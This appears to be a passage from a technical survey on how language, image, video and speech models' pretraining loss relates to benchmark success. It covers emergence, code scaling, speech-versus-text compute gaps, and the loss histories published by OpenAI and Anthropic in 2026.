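In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues offered a different explanation of emergence. As Du and colleagues summarise it, abilities seem to appear suddenly because researchers score them with nonlinear or discontinuous measures, though the model may be improving smoothly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gives each correct token the same probability.

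| Probability of each right token | Loss per token | Tokens right on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 90% | 34.9% |

Scores rise steadily on a test that gives credit for each token, but on a test that requires the whole answer they stay near zero and then rise steeply. Taking the logarithm of the success rate removes the jump, since the negative logarithm of the last column is exactly ten times the loss. A forecaster can then extrapolate a straight line, but for someone who needs the complete answer, the model still went from useless to right a third of the time.

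Du and colleagues tested this explanation on their exam questions. They replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right option, which changes continuously, and also with the Brier score:

Brier score = average over questions of Σ (y − q)²

The sum runs over the four options, q is the probability the model gives an option, and y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither measure was better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then both improved. The Brier score fell before that point, but only towards 0.75, so the models were becoming less confident in bad guesses.

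Discontinuous scoring therefore can't explain every apparent jump. Lourie and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025, citing later work in which some improvements were still sudden when measured differently.

This is compatible with the smooth formula for test loss that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found even on a test where accuracy stayed at the level of guessing, because loss and accuracy measure different things. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and a wrong one 0.03, and further training doubles both. The loss on the right answer falls by 0.69 nats, but the model still gives the wrong answer a higher probability, and the right one still has 40% of the probability that the two share. The model has become better at predicting what an answer looks like without learning which one is true. During such a phase, accuracy and the right answer's share of the probability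 stay flat even as the loss falls smoothly.

Whether an ability appears suddenly depends partly on how we measure it and partly on what the model is learning at the time. A forecaster can check this by tracking the loss on wrong answers as well as right ones. A widening gap between them would be an early sign that accuracy is about to rise, while the model still gets most questions wrong.

### Code

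Code has a much lower loss per token than prose, so the same drop in nats is a larger share of its loss. *Scaling Laws for Code*, the 2025 study whose two formulas disagreed about whether code has any irreducible loss, also trained three models with the same large budget. The best had 2.27 billion parameters, trained on 150 tokens per parameter, and reached 0.254 nats per token on production code. Lowering that by 0.05 nats would remove about a fifth of the model's total loss. One of the formulas puts the irreducible loss at 0.219 nats, which would make such a drop impossible because less than 0.035 nats could still be removed.

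The other two models, with 20 and 424 tokens per parameter, had losses of 0.257 and 0.259. Differences this small can matter, since a drop of 0.003 nats per token raised the chance of success from 3% to 59% for the program with five decisive tokens.

Loss also differs between programming languages. A separate paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025), trained 420 models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, each on up to 64 billion tokens of one of seven languages. The estimated irreducible loss was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Python also improved most with more parameters and data, while Rust improved much less. The paper attributes the order of irreducible loss to strictness, because rigid syntax and explicit types leave a programmer fewer ways to continue a line.

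Lower loss did not mean more working programs. In a related experiment with single-language models, the loss was about 0.75 nats per token for Python and 0.34 for C#. The same paper reports how larger models, trained on all seven languages together, performed on MultiPL-E, which contains much the same programming problems in many languages. The table shows the share of problems they solved.

| Language | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
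|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 14% | 20% | 22% | 34% |
| JavaScript | 7% | 22% | 24% | 36% |
| TypeScript | 16% | 23% | 30% | 40% |
| C# | 10% | 15% | 25% | 37% |

C#'s loss is less than half of Python's, but its success rates are similar, and the two smallest models did worse in C#. With about 160 problems per language, the standard error is nearly 4 points at the right of the table, so the small differences there may be noise. Part of the gap in loss may come from program length. C# programs contain more declarations and brackets, and if one takes 2.2 times as many tokens as the equivalent Python program, the two have the same total loss.

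The arrangement of the data mattered too. In another version of the training run, each piece of code was right next to its translation into another language, instead of at a random place in the corpus. Average success at 7 billion parameters rose only from 32% to 34%, but success in Java rose from 15% to 32%, while success in Python fell from 34% to 26%. The drop in Python could be noise, but the gain in Java is too large to be. An average over languages, whether of scores or of loss, can hide changes of this size.

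Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, re-examined the linear relationship that Huang and colleagues had found between loss and coding ability, comparing models from different developers. On the original three Python tests, loss and scores were no longer clearly correlated for several newer models. Xuyang and colleagues built a broader test that covered writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several languages. They measured loss on code from GitHub projects created in 2024, after the models' training data had been collected.

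Xuyang and colleagues also had to separate ability from formatting. A pretrained model may be able to solve a problem but leave a placeholder or return its answer in a format the test can't process. On one Python benchmark, StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers. The researchers briefly trained every model on fewer than 5,000 examples, chosen to teach the expected format without adding knowledge, and StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell to one. Several models whose scores had been too low for their loss moved closer to the common curve, as did some whose scores had been suspiciously high.

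After this correction, the logarithm of the score fell almost linearly with bits per character, with a correlation of −0.96. Equal drops in loss therefore multiply the score by about the same factor. For example, a drop that takes one model from 10% to 15% would take another from 40% to 60%. Xuyang and colleagues report an error of 0.057 for this fit and 0.115 for a straight line through the scores themselves. These errors are not quite comparable, because the first appears to be in the logarithm of the score and the second in the score.

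The multiplicative rule can't hold indefinitely because no score can exceed 100%. The lower part of an S-curve is approximately exponential when guessing scores zero, as it does in programming, and the middle is approximately straight. So the two teams may have measured different parts of the same kind of curve. The fit was much better for the combined test than for its parts. Results for code repair were especially noisy. Loss on Python predicted Python scores well, but loss on SQL, a language for querying databases, predicted SQL scores poorly. Xuyang and colleagues attribute the poor SQL fit to training data that were mostly Python, which left the models with uneven SQL skills.

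The definition of success matters even more for code than for multiple-choice questions, because a program must usually pass every check, and errors accumulate as programs get longer. If a project needs 20 functions and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole project works 36% of the time. If the model improves to 99% per function, the project works 82% of the time. On a benchmark of single functions, the same improvement would raise the score by only four points, to near the maximum.

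A model that can run its program and fix what fails will do better than this calculation suggests, and reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this without lowering its pretraining loss. A curve fitted to pretrained models that each write one short program will therefore probably underestimate what a trained coding agent can do at the same loss.

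## From image, video and speech loss to task success

Code can be judged by whether it passes its tests, but images and video can be judged in several ways. A model with lower visual loss might make better pictures, recognise more of what they show, or predict more accurately how objects behave. One of these abilities can improve without the others, and the evidence linking loss to picture quality is much stronger than the evidence linking it to recognition or physical prediction. Speech allows the closest comparison with text because it carries the same language.

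### Picture quality

The best evidence comes from the models behind Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, and measured their loss, the squared error on captioned photographs, every 50,000 steps. As loss fell, scores rose on GenEval and T2I-CompBench, two automatic tests of whether a picture matches its prompt. Human raters also tended to prefer pictures from models with a lower loss, and the same was true of video models trained on 16-frame clips. Neither the image nor the video models showed signs of levelling off.

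These models shared an encoder, a training objective and a network design. Esser and colleagues chose the objective by ranking 61 variants on picture quality instead of loss. They used FID, where lower is better, and CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption. The two metrics often gave different rankings. On ImageNet, the variant with the best CLIP score (0.256) had an FID of 80, while another had a CLIP score of 0.253 and an FID of 44.

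Loss would also have been a poor guide for choosing the encoder. An encoder that kept 16 numbers per image position instead of 4 rebuilt photographs far more faithfully and led to better pictures as the models grew. But its output was harder to predict, so choosing the encoder with the lowest loss could well have been a mistake.

Even within one model family, lower loss did not improve every capability. The table shows how often models of four sizes met different kinds of request on GenEval after further training at a higher resolution.

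| Transformer blocks | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 58% | 72% | 52% | 78% | 16% |
| 24 | 62% | 74% | 63% | 67% | 34% |
| 30 | 64% | 80% | 65% | 73% | 33% |
| 38 | 68% | 84% | 66% | 74% | 40% |

The larger models were much better at putting objects in the right places, but the smallest was the best at colours. Some of these differences may be noise. A separate experiment kept the network and number of training steps the same but replaced half of the original captions with more detailed machine-written ones. The overall score rose from 43% to 50%, and the position score rose from 6.5% to 18%.

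Visual appeal can also stay the same while the content gets worse. The Stable Diffusion 3 models process the prompt with three text encoders. When Esser and colleagues switched off the largest one, raters found the pictures just as attractive, but the reduced model won only 38% of comparisons with the full model on how accurately the pictures displayed written words.

### Recognising what a picture shows

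Recognizing objects and rebuilding exact pixels require different things from an image encoder. Tong and colleagues tested each layer of SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images and their captions. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to identify the objects in ImageNet photographs, and a decoder to rebuild the photographs. From the first layer to the last, classification accuracy rose from 12.8% to 86.3%, while the squared error of the rebuilt photographs grew more than sevenfold. A loss measured on the last layer's output therefore gives more weight to a picture's content, and less to its exact pixels, than a loss measured on the pixels.

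This choice had a large effect on the models that Tong and colleagues trained on text and images together. The table compares three encoders using the same training data and compute. Two of them, SD-VAE and FLUX.1, learned to rebuild pixels. DPGBench scores how well generated pictures follow long, detailed prompts.

| Image encoder | Text perplexity | Text loss, nats per token | DPGBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
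| SD-VAE | 15.13 | 2.717 | 0.470 |
| FLUX.1 | 14.96 | 2.705 | 0.498 |
| SigLIP 2 | 15.06 | 2.712 | 0.570 |

The text losses differ by only 0.012 nats, and the encoder with the lowest text loss does not have the best image score. Models with SigLIP 2 were also the best at answering questions about pictures. On WISE, which tests whether generated pictures reflect factual knowledge, they scored three to four times as high as models with the other two encoders. The visual losses are not comparable between encoders, so they can't explain these differences.

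Tong and colleagues also replaced their fixed weights on the two losses with ones that adjusted during training. This raised the DPGBench score with SigLIP 2 from 0.570 to 0.612, but it also raised text loss by 0.02 nats per token.

The mix of training data also changed what the models could do. Adding unlabelled video to a text corpus left the loss on web text about the same, or slightly lower. Among captioned images, those with rewritten captions helped most with answering questions, while attractive stock photographs helped most with generation. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text all answered more questions correctly than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. A developer who measured only the text loss would have missed nearly all of these differences.

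Training on images can even change how a model performs on text alone. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu and colleagues compared models trained with real images to models trained with every image blanked out. The two had nearly the same loss on pure text and nearly the same average score on 15 language benchmarks. But on spatial problems described only in words, the largest model trained with real images was better at locating objects, navigating and planning through much of its training. It had no consistent advantage in geometry or physical common sense. There was only one pair of training runs at each size, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that training on images can affect a model's abilities without noticeably changing its average text loss.

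Current models still make more mistakes with images than with text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that most people find easy, 58% of which include an image. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% on a stricter measure, the chance of answering all four variants in a family correctly four times each.

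Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Perception errors can occur only on questions with images, so those questions must have produced at least 1.9 times as many wrong answers per question as text-only questions. A language model classified the errors by cause. When a second model classified them, the share of perception errors was 72%.

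Extra reasoning did little to help with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on the stricter measure fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics and symbol manipulation but by only 3 in vision. A model that has misread a picture usually can't recover the right answer by thinking longer. People had the opposite profile, with their highest accuracy on vision (84%) and their lowest on mathematics and symbols (76%) in the larger pool of questions from which the exam was drawn.

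The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the 73% doesn't measure how often models misread images in ordinary use. They also did not measure loss, so the errors could come from a visual loss that is still too high, an encoder that discards the relevant detail, or training data that rarely require careful counting.

Other recent tests also show that visual ability is uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides perception into 21 abilities. On 62% of its counting questions, none of eight models gave a correct answer in three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the comparison later, came first outright in 11 abilities but trailed Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. By contrast, *FlowBench* (2026) finds that GPT-6 Astra beats people in every category of spatial questions about real scenes. It correctly answered 94% of questions about relations,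 such as which object is closer, compared with 87% for people. On simulated scenes, people beat every model that had not been trained for the task. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the margins are only indicative.

### Predicting how the world behaves

A video can look real and still be physically wrong. The 2024 survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future* cites studies in which generators such as OpenAI's Sora made striking videos with errors in gravity, the flow of liquids or the effects of heat. It also describes an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which scaled-up video diffusion models reproduced familiar kinds of scenes perfectly but failed on unfamiliar ones and on new combinations of familiar elements. The survey calls this "case-based" generalization, meaning the models imitated similar cases instead of applying a general rule.

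Ordinary held-out loss can miss this kind of failure. Suppose every training video shows an object dropped from 2 metres or less. An object dropped from height h takes √(2h/g) to land, or 0.64 seconds from 2 metres. A model that has learned the formula and a model that copies the most similar example could have nearly the same loss on new videos from the same range. From 8 metres, the object should take 1.28 seconds to land, but the copying model would still show it landing after 0.64 seconds, at twice the right average speed. To tell the two models apart, we would have to measure loss on drops from heights missing from the training data.

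A later survey, *World Models* (2026), concludes that video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics, for example that objects usually fall and liquids flow, but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. A model could learn to predict motion accurately without such constraints, just as language models learn grammar without built-in rules. The survey leaves open whether a model can learn such prediction from video alone or must also act on the world.

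The navigation experiments of Tong and colleagues are some evidence that training on ordinary video helps a model navigate much better. Their model received four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and had to predict the next view. They tested it by having it plan eight steps ahead, searching for the movements whose predicted final view was closest to a picture of the goal. Training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of ordinary video led to more accurate routes than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. In a separate test with 200 billion tokens in total, performance levelled off once navigation data made up 1% of them. The model also followed instructions such as "get out of the shadow!", although its navigation training had used only numerical movements.

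Much of what the model needed for navigation must therefore have come from general training. This is consistent with the result of Kang and colleagues, because the experiments tested different things. Predicting how a room looks after a left turn requires a good understanding of space, but little knowledge of collisions or liquids. The robot's surroundings may also have resembled scenes in the ordinary videos.

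Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, accept that large video models have developed some physical coherence. They argue that researchers should test whether objects persist when they should and whether causes have the right effects, rather than judge these models by visual fidelity.

### Speech: the same language in another form

Speech and text can convey the same sentences, so researchers can give speech models and text models the same language tests. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, trained more than 50 models with 20 to 823 million parameters on speech alone. An encoder turned each second of sound into 25 units from a list of 500, and the models learned to predict the next unit. Cuervo and Marxer compared these models with the Pythia family of text models.

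Each test item was a pair, and a model succeeded if it gave the better option a higher probability. In the grammar test, one sentence was grammatical and the other was not. In the two story tests, the model chose between the real ending and either a random ending from another story or one that seemed plausible but didn't make sense. For both speech and text, scores closely tracked loss, rising as it fell, until they began to level off. Cuervo and Marxer fitted each score Q to compute C as a power law, Q ∝ C^γ.

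| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Speech compute that matches ten times the text compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | about 1,400 times |
| Ending from another story | 0.039 | 0.025 | about 36 times |
| Plausible wrong ending | 0.046 | 0.017 | about 500 times |

Ten times the compute would raise a grammar score of 60% to about 70% for a text model but only 63% for a speech model. Cuervo and Marxer summarise this as linguistic ability growing up to three orders of magnitude more slowly in speech, but the gap depends on how much compute increases. A speech model needs about nine times its compute to match the grammar gain a text model gets from doubling its own, and nearly two million times to match the gain from a hundredfold increase.

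Loss alone suggests a smaller gap between speech and text. In Cuervo and Marxer's fit for speech, ten times the compute leaves 75% of the reducible loss, compared with 67% in an earlier fit for text. A speech model would need about 27 times the compute to reach 67%, which is close to the 36 times needed on the easier story test but far below the 1,400 times needed on grammar. The same fractional drop in reducible loss therefore seems to improve grammar much less in speech than in text, probably because speech units also carry information about sound, so part of each drop comes from better predicting how someone speaks.

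The exponents are uncertain. Guessing scores 50% on all three tests, and the best speech model reached only 57% on the harder story test, so the exponent for that test comes from a narrow range of scores just above chance. A power law also can't hold as scores approach 100%. Cuervo and Marxer note that the Pythia models had trained on more data than was optimal for their size, so better text models might widen the gap.

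Cuervo and Marxer's experiment with longer speech units shows that a loss curve can be a misleading guide to test scores. They merged frequent sequences of units into single tokens, much as text tokenizers merge letters, which cut the number of tokens by about 40%. Loss fell with compute at least as well as before, but test scores improved more slowly, and scores on the harder story test did not seem to improve at all. They had no explanation for this difference.

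Later researchers have questioned how much of the gap is due to speech itself. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, started from pretrained text models and trained them on sequences that switch between speech and text. Their models' scores on the story tests improved much faster with compute than Cuervo and Marxer's speech-only curves predicted. The best use of compute also shifted toward larger models and less data. At 2 × 10^20 FLOP, the best model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4.2 billion tokens, whereas the optimum under the speech-only scaling law was 463 million parameters and 72 billion tokens.

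Maimon and colleagues also found that ranking models by validation loss could put them in the wrong order. They compared a model trained on real recordings with one trained on a mixture of real recordings and synthetic stories.

| Training speech | Loss on real speech, nats per token | Ending from another story | Plausible wrong ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 1.961 | 72.2% | 54.9% |
| Real and synthetic | 1.983 | 81.5% | 59.8% |

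The model with the higher loss did better on both story tests. Part of its advantage came from training on the voice used in the tests. With other voices, its lead on the easier test shrank from 9 points to 3. Maimon and colleagues suspect that the validation recordings, mostly audiobooks, do not fully reflect how well the model handles meaning.

*Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) argues that they trained too few model sizes at each compute budget to locate the best one reliably. It also argues that both studies used units that discard most acoustic detail, so their results may not apply to models that have to reproduce a voice or other sounds.

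In *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on speech represented as 80 frames per second, about 20 times the number of text tokens needed for the same words. Most automatic ratings of sound quality soon reached the level of real recordings and then stopped improving. But a measure of language, which compares how often short sequences of speech sounds occur in generated and real speech, kept improving as the loss fell. Image models may follow a similar pattern, producing images that look convincing before their content is correct.

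Their largest model, with 16 billion parameters, was given more preceding speech and extra features from a speech-recognition system. Its loss was 0.0047, below the irreducible loss of 0.0055 estimated by the scaling law for the original design. That estimate therefore reflected a limit of the design and its inputs. The model generated expressive speech in several voices and languages but still couldn't stay coherent for long. Ramapuram and colleagues also note that Cuervo and Marxer used the same training settings at every compute budget, which usually hurts the performance of larger runs, so the original estimate of the gap may be too high.

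### Putting gains on one scale

One way to compare progress across modalities is to express each gain as equivalent compute. For a given test, take a reference method and find the smallest amount of compute with which it reaches a score S. Call this C(S). The size of an improvement from S1 to S2 is then the ratio C(S2)/C(S1). If scores follow Q ∝ C^γ, this becomes

equivalent compute = (S2/S1)^(1/γ)

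Like any multiple of compute, this measure needs no floor and no common token, so it works equally well for models trained on squared error. It also gives small gains at a difficult stage more weight than the score alone does. Under Cuervo and Marxer's exponents, raising a grammar score from 60% to 63% takes 2.1 times the compute in text and 10 times the compute in speech.

The main difficulty is that this scale measures how hard a gain was to achieve. In that example, the two models make the same gain in grammar, but the speech model's gain looks much larger. If we instead call two gains equal when they take the same multiple of compute, a tenfold increase counts as equal progress in text and speech, even though it improves grammar three times as much in text. The increase in speech compute needed to match a tenfold increase in text compute also depends on the test, ranging from 36-fold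 to 1,400-fold.

The measured gap between speech and text depends just as much on the speech-encoding method used as the reference. Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026), in *GSLM2*, measured the gap in data instead of compute. They trained speech models on up to 6 million hours of conversation, and text models on transcripts of the same recordings. With an older way of encoding speech, a model would have needed roughly 10,000 times as much data to match the text model's average score on three tests. With a better encoder and six parallel streams of units, from layers that capture different properties of speech, the factor fell to about 100 for the same language and tests.

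The audiobook results show that even the new factor depends on the test. Each model in the table had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 60,000 hours of speech or the matching text.

| Test (guessing scores 50%) | Text model | Older speech model | GSLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real word or invented word | 83.8% | 73.9% | 79.3% |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 71.5% | 62.4% | 71.8% |
| Ending from another story | 89.2% | 75.1% | 84.5% |
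| Right or wrong form of a word, including rare words | 94.2% | 65.5% | 78.5% |
| Right or wrong grammatical agreement, including rare words | 85.4% | 60.7% | 69.9% |

On the standard grammar test, GSLM2 matched the text model with the same amount of data, so the equivalent factor would be about 1. It was still 15 points behind on the agreement test, which also concerns grammar. Higuchi and colleagues also used a score to choose between two sentences that leaves out how long each unit lasts and how the streams depend on one another. This score differs from the full model's probability, so a better result need not mean a lower total loss.

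Equivalent compute also depends on which compute we count. Maimon and colleagues started from text models and left out the compute used to train them, because those models were already available. That is sensible for a developer deciding what to build next. But their speech models got much of their language ability from text, so the method can't measure how much compute it takes to learn a language from speech.

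The ratio can become meaningless at either end of a curve. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026) trained models to match sounds with written descriptions. Scores on speech tests barely improved until training compute reached about 10^18 FLOP, while scores on music and other sounds improved from the start. Below that point, a tiny gain on a speech test would correspond to an enormous and very uncertain multiple of compute. At the other end, Ramapuram and colleagues' curves predict that no amount of compute would make their design match real speech on some ratings of content, so C(S) would not exist for a score that high.

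Equivalent compute is therefore most useful for comparing methods on one test in one modality. Using it to compare text with images would require asking the same questions in both forms, for example by giving one model a photograph and another a written description of the same scene. The description would have to contain everything needed to answer the question without pointing out the answer, which is difficult for tasks such as counting. Picture quality has no counterpart in text, so we cannot use compute to measure how much a picture must improve to match a given improvement in a proof.

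## Ability gained without a drop in pretraining loss

Developers can also make a model better at tasks without lowering its pretraining loss. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher on a broad index of capability. The evidence comes from loss histories that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026. Both companies measured loss on code, and neither history includes a loss for images or video.

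### How a model improves after pretraining

Researchers call the network that comes out of pretraining the base model, and the published histories record its loss. Reinforcement learning starts from a copy of this network. The copy attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each final answer. Training then changes the parameters, for each attempt, in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × gradient of ln q(attempt)

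The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the average covers all attempts at that problem. The gradient is the direction of change that makes the attempt more probable. Right attempts therefore become more likely and wrong ones less likely. This training changes the network, and its loss on ordinary text may be slightly worse than the base model's, because this stage doesn't reward it for predicting text that people wrote.

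Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the base model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible outcome of training is

q_new(attempt) ∝ q_base(attempt) × exp(reward / β)

Training raises the probability of every right attempt relative to every wrong one by the same factor, k = exp(1/β), so the odds of success also rise by a factor of k. If k is 100, a model that solved a problem 5% of the time will solve it 84% of the time. On the S-curve that relates accuracy to loss, this is a sideways shift of (ln k)/s, provided that guessing scores zero, the ceiling is 100% and all the problems are equally hard. With the slope of 12 per nat used earlier, the shift is 0.38 nats. The trained model does as well as a model without this training whose loss is 0.38 nats lower, although its recorded loss hasn't changed.

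Letting a model reason for longer when it is used can raise its success rate without changing its parameters. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 35% of the time. If it rereads its work and fixes four out of five mistakes, those rates rise to 98% and 82%. Repeated attempts also help. With a 5% chance of success per attempt and a reliable way to recognise a right answer, 20 independent attempts succeed 64% of the time. Reinforcement learning works well with long reasoning because it can reward the habit of checking.

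According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that such written reasoning does not reduce perplexity. This is because researchers measure loss by having the model give a probability for each next token in a held-out file immediately, without writing notes first. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. Only pretraining affects the base model's loss.

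### Equal losses, different scores

Anthropic measures ability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index uses item response theory, a method for placing test-takers and tests on one scale. In its usual form, the expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's capability, b the benchmark's difficulty and a how steeply scores rise with capability. Because benchmarks of different difficulty share the scale, a model need not take all of them. The scale assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A point has no natural size, and a step from 130 to 140 equals one from 170 to 180 only under the assumptions of the fit.

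*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the values in both companies' charts. The table combines its figures for OpenAI with the two rounded figures from overfeed.news.

| OpenAI model | Loss of the base model | Index, Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
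| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Some of the difference probably comes from the extra computation o3 uses when it answers, and the loss figures don't show how much each contributes.

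GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answered without long reasoning, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how many index points a given drop in loss adds. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 nats lower and its score 10 points higher. At that rate, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have required a drop of about 0.06 nats, but the actual drop was 0.002. This estimate is based on a single pair of models.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern.

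| Anthropic model | Loss of the base model | Index, Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus (early 2024) | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
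| Claude Fable 5.1 (August 2026) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model (August 2026) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model (September 2026) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Across the three Sonnet models, the index rose 10.5 points with no visible change in loss. Most of that gain came with Claude 3.7, the first of the three that could reason at length before answering. Later, Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, and Fable 5.2 scored 4.8 points higher than Fable 5.1 with a loss 0.011 lower. Over the longer run, though, the index rose as loss fell. The only exception among the 2026 models is Opus 5.5, which scored higher than the August internal model despite having a higher loss.

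Small differences in the index deserve little weight. The research group Epoch AI, which created the original index, gives o3 a score of 147, with a range of about 145 to 149, while Anthropic's version gives it 149. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, as 机器之心 points out, which probably favours Claude. Neither problem is large enough to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

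The losses in the two columns are not directly comparable. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) notes that each company uses its own code as the test set, so only the slopes can be compared, not the levels. For example, the 2.27-billion-parameter code model described earlier reached 0.254 nats per token on its own test code, about the same as Mythos Preview. Slopes in nats also depend on how long each company's tokens are, so percentage changes are a better comparison. Loss fell by a similar percentage at both companies, 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra and 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2.

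Individual pairs could be unrepresentative, so a wider sample is useful. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model on text that postdated all the models' training data, corrected it for the tokenizer, and fitted

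index = constant + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on a lower loss. The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores.

The release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time, including better post-training, longer reasoning and perhaps training data better suited to benchmarks. Ivanov's estimate therefore measures progress that the loss doesn't capture, and reinforcement learning is only part of that progress. He is also unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

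### The break in early 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year afterwards, seven times as fast. o3's gain was equivalent to a drop of 0.06 nats, which would have taken nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

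The size of the speed-up is uncertain. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times and adds that the capability index did not speed up as much. The slow line also averages over an uneven history. At 0.022 nats a year, loss falls by 0.07 to 0.09 nats over the three or four years before the break, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. Mowshowitz observes that loss then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's loss thus dropped quickly, stayed nearly flat for years and then dropped quickly again.

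If AI tools have made pretraining research much faster, loss could keep falling at the new rate or even faster. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more mundane explanation and criticises METR's analysis for omitting it. It suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with computing power to spare. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

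Anthropic's figures give some support to gw. They imply a fall of about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.025 a year from then to Mythos Preview. The internal models of August to November 2026 improved at about 0.05 a year, three times the earliest rate, but over only three months. If research had accelerated generally, Anthropic should have shown a larger break in the trend too, since its researchers have similar tools. But two companies and so few models are too little evidence to settle the question.

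The timing of progress on the index also suggests that ability can improve faster without a faster drop in loss. In a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at that time. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups.

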